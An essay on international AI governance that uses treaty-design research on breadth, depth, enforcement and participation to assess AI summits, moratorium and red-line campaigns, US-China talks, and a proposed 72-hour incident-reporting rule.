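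International agreements differ in breadth, depth and scope. Breadth is the number of states that join. Depth is how much the agreement demands, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, measure by how far states must depart from what they would have done without it. Scope is the range of subjects the agreement covers. People who recommend a "narrow" agreement may mean few members or few subjects, which are largely unrelated. A ban on one kind of weapon that every state joins has narrow scope but the broadest possible membership. The New Delhi declaration had broad membership and scope but was very shallow.

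### Starting with many signers

A weak text can give later critics words to quote. Soviet dissidents and campaigners against British cluster munitions both used phrases that had looked harmless when governments accepted them. A government that stays out has promised nothing, and more signers means more parliaments where someone can quote the text.

Governments can also tighten a weak text later. In a framework treaty, they first agree that a problem exists and arrange to keep meeting, then add obligations in separate protocols. The Vienna Convention set no targets for cutting the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but the Montreal Protocol later added them. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, describes the result as very close to full cooperation, with nearly every country a member and the most harmful substances being phased out.

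Barrett (2008) notes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that almost every state has joined the UN's framework convention on climate change, and that compliance is perfect because the convention doesn't require anyone to cut emissions. In 1988 a conference in Toronto proposed cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005, but by 2004 emissions had risen by 32 percent. Since the target was global, no particular government was responsible for missing it. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to meet the Toronto target at home, but none of them did.

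So far the AI summits look more like the climate convention than the ozone convention, since their language on severe risk weakened instead of growing firmer. Starting with many signatories and weak commitments makes sense only if governments also agree on a way to tighten the text, and none of the summit declarations contains one.

### The orchestra that made few mistakes

Downs and colleagues illustrate the case for depth with a story about a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than they used to, and fifteen in a neighbouring district that has made no cuts. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

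Governments rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break, so a good record of compliance may only show that they promised what they were going to do anyway. The first American-Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear missiles froze land-based launchers at roughly the numbers each side already had or was building. The next, SALT II, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Even the Montreal Protocol on ozone may be an example, since most of the cuts in emissions came before governments ratified it.

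Two arms treaties seem to count against this argument. One eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe and the other cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40 percent, and neither provided for penalties. Downs and colleagues accept that some deep agreements lack enforcement, but they doubt that these two were as deep as they look. The Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody can say how many missiles it would have kept without the treaties.

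They also explain why deeper agreements usually need stronger enforcement. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that lowers tariffs by 5 percent will hold if a country that cheats faces retaliation for two periods. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The exact figures depend on assumptions about what each country gains, but trade history fits the pattern. Under the old trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the penalty, and governments authorised sanctions only once. When they agreed to much deeper cuts in the 1990s, they also removed the veto.

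The new rules had an effect. Barrett recounts that in 2003 the European Union was about to impose tariffs on Florida citrus fruit and other politically sensitive goods, because the United States had kept steel tariffs that broke the rules. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. No AI declaration gives anyone a comparable power to retaliate.

Weak texts may also reduce the demand for action, a worry much like Hathaway's about human rights treaties. Campaigners who spent months on one also have less energy for anything else. David Sacks's reaction to the White House accord gives this worry some support, but Aguirre's demands after the leaders' speeches at the UN count against it. The AI record doesn't yet show that weak texts have made stronger ones less likely.

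### Why three countries may do more than two hundred

Barrett (1998) examines how many countries can keep a demanding agreement going when no world government can force them to stay. The number depends on whether the members' threat to stop cooperating is believable.

Suppose that cooperating costs a country 10 units and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 4. A country that cooperates alone loses 6. If three cooperate, each receives 12, for a net gain of 2. If one of them left, the other two would each receive only 8, less than their cost of 10, so they would stop cooperating too and the first to leave would get nothing. Each of the three therefore has good reason to stay.

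With four members, each gains 6. If one leaves, the other three still gain 2 each by carrying on, so their threat to stop isn't believable. The country that leaves can therefore expect to gain 12 while contributing nothing. This makes full cooperation among the four impossible in this example, even though all of them would prefer it.

Barrett finds that the whole world can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it. A treaty among 200 countries can hold only if the other 199 would stop cooperating when one left. At a cost of 10 each, they would do so only if each country's cooperation were worth no more than about 0.05 to each of the others, which limits a member's overall gain to about 0.05 too. If the benefit were 4, as before, universal cooperation would leave each country 790 better off, but it would not last.

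In the model, a threat strong enough to stop a country from leaving is more than strong enough to stop it from cheating, so campaigners should worry more about getting countries to join and stay. In AI, the United States and China both stayed out of the Paris Call of November 2026, and better monitoring of the signers would not bring them in.

Barrett sometimes prefers broad treaties to small clubs. *Consensus Treaties* (Barrett 2002) describes treaties whose members insist on everyone joining and then set the demands at the best level that full participation allows. Countries will often do better with such a "broad but shallow" treaty than with a "narrow but deep" one, because a little effort from everyone can add up to more than a great deal from a few. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, Barrett (2015) called the acceptance of the Paris climate agreement by 195 states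 a remarkable diplomatic achievement, but asked whether they could agree only because it demanded so little.

### How real is the trade-off?

A treaty may not always have to ask for less to gain members. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces this supposed trade-off to an assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. For example, eleven countries, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, might choose one limit for all members by majority vote. If all eleven join, they choose the limit the sixth country prefers. If only the five most willing join, they choose the limit the third country prefers, which is stricter. Reluctant members weaken the treaty because the same limit has to apply to everyone.

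If each country can accept its own limit, this problem disappears, and a reluctant country can join without weakening the others' promises. The Montreal Protocol worked this way. It came into force in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community, but they accounted for 82 percent of the world's CFC consumption.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, looked for the trade-off in 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. Treaties with specific numerical targets received about 30 percent fewer ratifications than comparable treaties without them. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. Treaties with a procedure for settling disputes received 29 percent more ratifications, and those with provisions for assisting developing countries received more than seven times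 as many.

These results are encouraging, but less so than they first appear. Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had an enforcement provision, and they concede that most such provisions may be too weak to put anyone off. Their data also leave out agreements that governments failed to conclude, where the conflict between depth and breadth was probably worst. That conflict may be worst in a group's first agreement. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off appears in the first trade deal among a group of states but not in later ones.

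The result on assistance is the most useful one for AI. An agreement that gave the Group of 77 some of the help it has long asked for could require monitoring in return and might lose few members.

### Two developers against ninety signers

In the simplest version of Barrett's model all countries are alike, but in frontier AI they are extremely unequal. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Each state's contribution to safety is its share of frontier development, multiplied by the strength of its commitment, minus the activity that moves elsewhere:

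contribution = share × strength − activity that moves elsewhere

Computing power can serve as a proxy for a country's share of frontier development. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 percent of the power in the largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for everyone else. Strength is the fraction of a country's frontier development that comes under safeguards the government would not otherwise have required, so a government gets no credit for promising what it already does. The last term matters because a developer that faces a strict rule in one country may train its models in another, much as strict carbon limits can drive factories abroad.

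The strengths and losses in this table are invented. The assumption that the ninety signers include every other country with any frontier AI development is generous.

| Agreement | Share covered | Strength | Share × strength | Moves elsewhere | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninety signers, including the United States and China | 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ninety signers without either | 10 | 0.30 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
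| The United States and China only | 90 | 0.30 | 27 | 10 | 17 |
| The United States only | 75 | 0.30 | 22.5 | 12 | 10.5 |

The two large developers do far better together than the ninety, even though in the table they lose as much activity as the rest of the world now carries out. Without them, the ninety could contribute at most 10, even if they put all their development under new safeguards and none of it moved. The United States and China would exceed that maximum at a strength of just over 0.22, even after the same loss of 10.

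The weak text signed by everyone does better than the two-country deal in two situations. The first is when the deal only repeats existing policy, so its strength is zero. The second is when activity moves abroad very easily. If 25 of the 27 points moved, the deal would be worth no more than the weak text. American companies could cause this kind of loss by training models in foreign data centres, so a rule should apply to a company wherever it trains.

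Campaigners also have to consider their chances of success. If they could pursue only one option and were certain to get the weak text, the two-country deal would need a 12 percent chance of success to be equally good. But if the weak text had a one in four chance of growing into a strong one, with a strength of 0.30 for everybody, its expected contribution would rise from 2 to 9, and the two-country deal would need a slightly better than even chance to match it. The case for starting broad therefore depends heavily on whether anyone will tighten the text later, and the summits have given little reason to expect that.

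Computing power measures the size of an industry, which is a poor guide to some dangers. If a small laboratory could release a model that helps someone design a pathogen, the last country without safeguards could matter as much as the largest developer. Having many signatories is worth more against that kind of risk than it appears from the table.

### A moratorium and a set of red lines

In October 2026 more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) shows that they included members of IFEX, an international network of free-expression groups. Such groups are used to holding governments to their human rights promises, so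 they could become the experienced accusers that AI safety lacked at Bletchley.

The word "moratorium" would be easy to quote against a government that had accepted one. The government would have to explain every new frontier model its companies trained, though it could still argue about which models count as frontier. Checking compliance would be much harder, because inspectors would have to know what the world's largest data centres were running. Nolan (2026) reports that more than 1,200 AI workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, some of them senior executives, asked the American government in July to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. Their request suggests that the tools are not ready. Until they are, each large developer under a moratorium would have reason to suspect the others of continuing in secret.

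The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, is narrower in scope. A red line is something no AI system may do or be used to do. More than 200 people signed, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. They wanted governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, governments did not appear to have agreed on any.

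The strategy is to combine strong commitments with broad membership by forbidding only a few things. Its weakness so far is that no government has signed, so critics can call the missed deadline a failure but can't accuse a minister of breaking a promise. The Call may be more useful against companies. Senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and their colleagues could ask what they have done at work to act on it.

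eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes a possible route: countries draft their own lines, scientists publish standards for verifying them, international meetings endorse them, and governments eventually negotiate a treaty. The choice of lines would decide whether anyone could check them. If governments agreed that AI systems must never break into other people's computers, the owner of a hacked server could show that one had. If they agreed only on "meaningful human control", a government could always say that it still had it.

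### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments said they would begin talks on AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want to limit the talks to a modest exchange between technical experts, who would compare how they test models for help with cyberattacks or weapons and how they reduce those dangers. Neither side would make its safeguards conditional on the other's, and export controls would stay off the agenda. They think bargaining would fail until the two governments trust each other more. A May 2024 meeting in Geneva went badly because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

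Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that put some constraints on both countries' AI. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two sides could set up a mechanism for managing crises and define red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft.

Even modest talks are attractive under the calculation above. The two countries together have about 90 percent of the computing power, so a strength of 0.05 would be worth 4.5 points before losses, more than twice as much as the weak text with ninety signers. But if each side does only what it had already decided to do, the strength is zero. The talks would have to change what officials want, for example by showing them a danger that their own tests had missed.

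Talks without a text also leave critics little to quote. The most useful statement for them so far is from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who said the aim was to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Critics could quote this whenever Washington lets a company publish a powerful model for anyone to download, which they could see without an inspector. The quote would be less useful against Beijing, which confirmed only that there would be a dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep pressure over open models out of the talks. That may be necessary to get China to attend, but it avoids the subject on which Bessent's statement is easiest to test.

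MacCarthy and Schonander's model for any shared understanding is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is short, clear and easy to quote, but outsiders can't inspect a nuclear command system. MacCarthy and Schonander themselves believe that each country had its own reasons for the policy, so the statement has almost no depth on the measure Downs and colleagues use.

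### Bans that every country could accept

Dario Amodei's proposal to the Security Council takes the opposite approach to membership by starting with bans that every country can support. In Barrett's model, getting every country to join is easiest when joining requires almost nothing of them, so the proposal could succeed yet achieve little. Amodei's example was biological weapons, which most states have already renounced by treaty. A promise not to make them with AI would add little, and probably only spies or insiders could see a government break it.

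The rest of Amodei's proposal is more substantial. Xinhua reports that, besides systems for verifying promises, he wanted common standards for testing models and a way to give notice of AI incidents that affect global security. Notification is the most promising of these for critics.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a security policy centre in Geneva, suggests special scrutiny for models whose training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies would also have to report serious incidents within about 72 hours, as New York's RAISE Act requires. The article cites aviation and nuclear safety as fields where governments began with narrow, practical measures and built on them. The proposal is precise enough to use, but the article overstates how far governments already agree, because its evidence includes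 companies' own frameworks and a discussion draft in the US Congress.

"Within 72 hours" leaves little room for interpretation. The owner of an attacked system usually has some record of when the attack happened, and a government knows when it received the report, so a critic who obtained both dates could show that a company reported late. Hugging Face could have done this after the July break-in. An incident that stays inside a company would be harder to catch, because the check would depend on employees willing to speak.

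Such a rule would also avoid most of the trade-off that Gilligan describes. Every member would accept the same deadline, but a country without a frontier developer would give up almost nothing and would learn sooner about attacks that might reach it. Nearly all the burden would fall on the United States and China. Ninety other signatures would not make up for missing those two, though they might help persuade China, which wants to lead many of those countries on AI.
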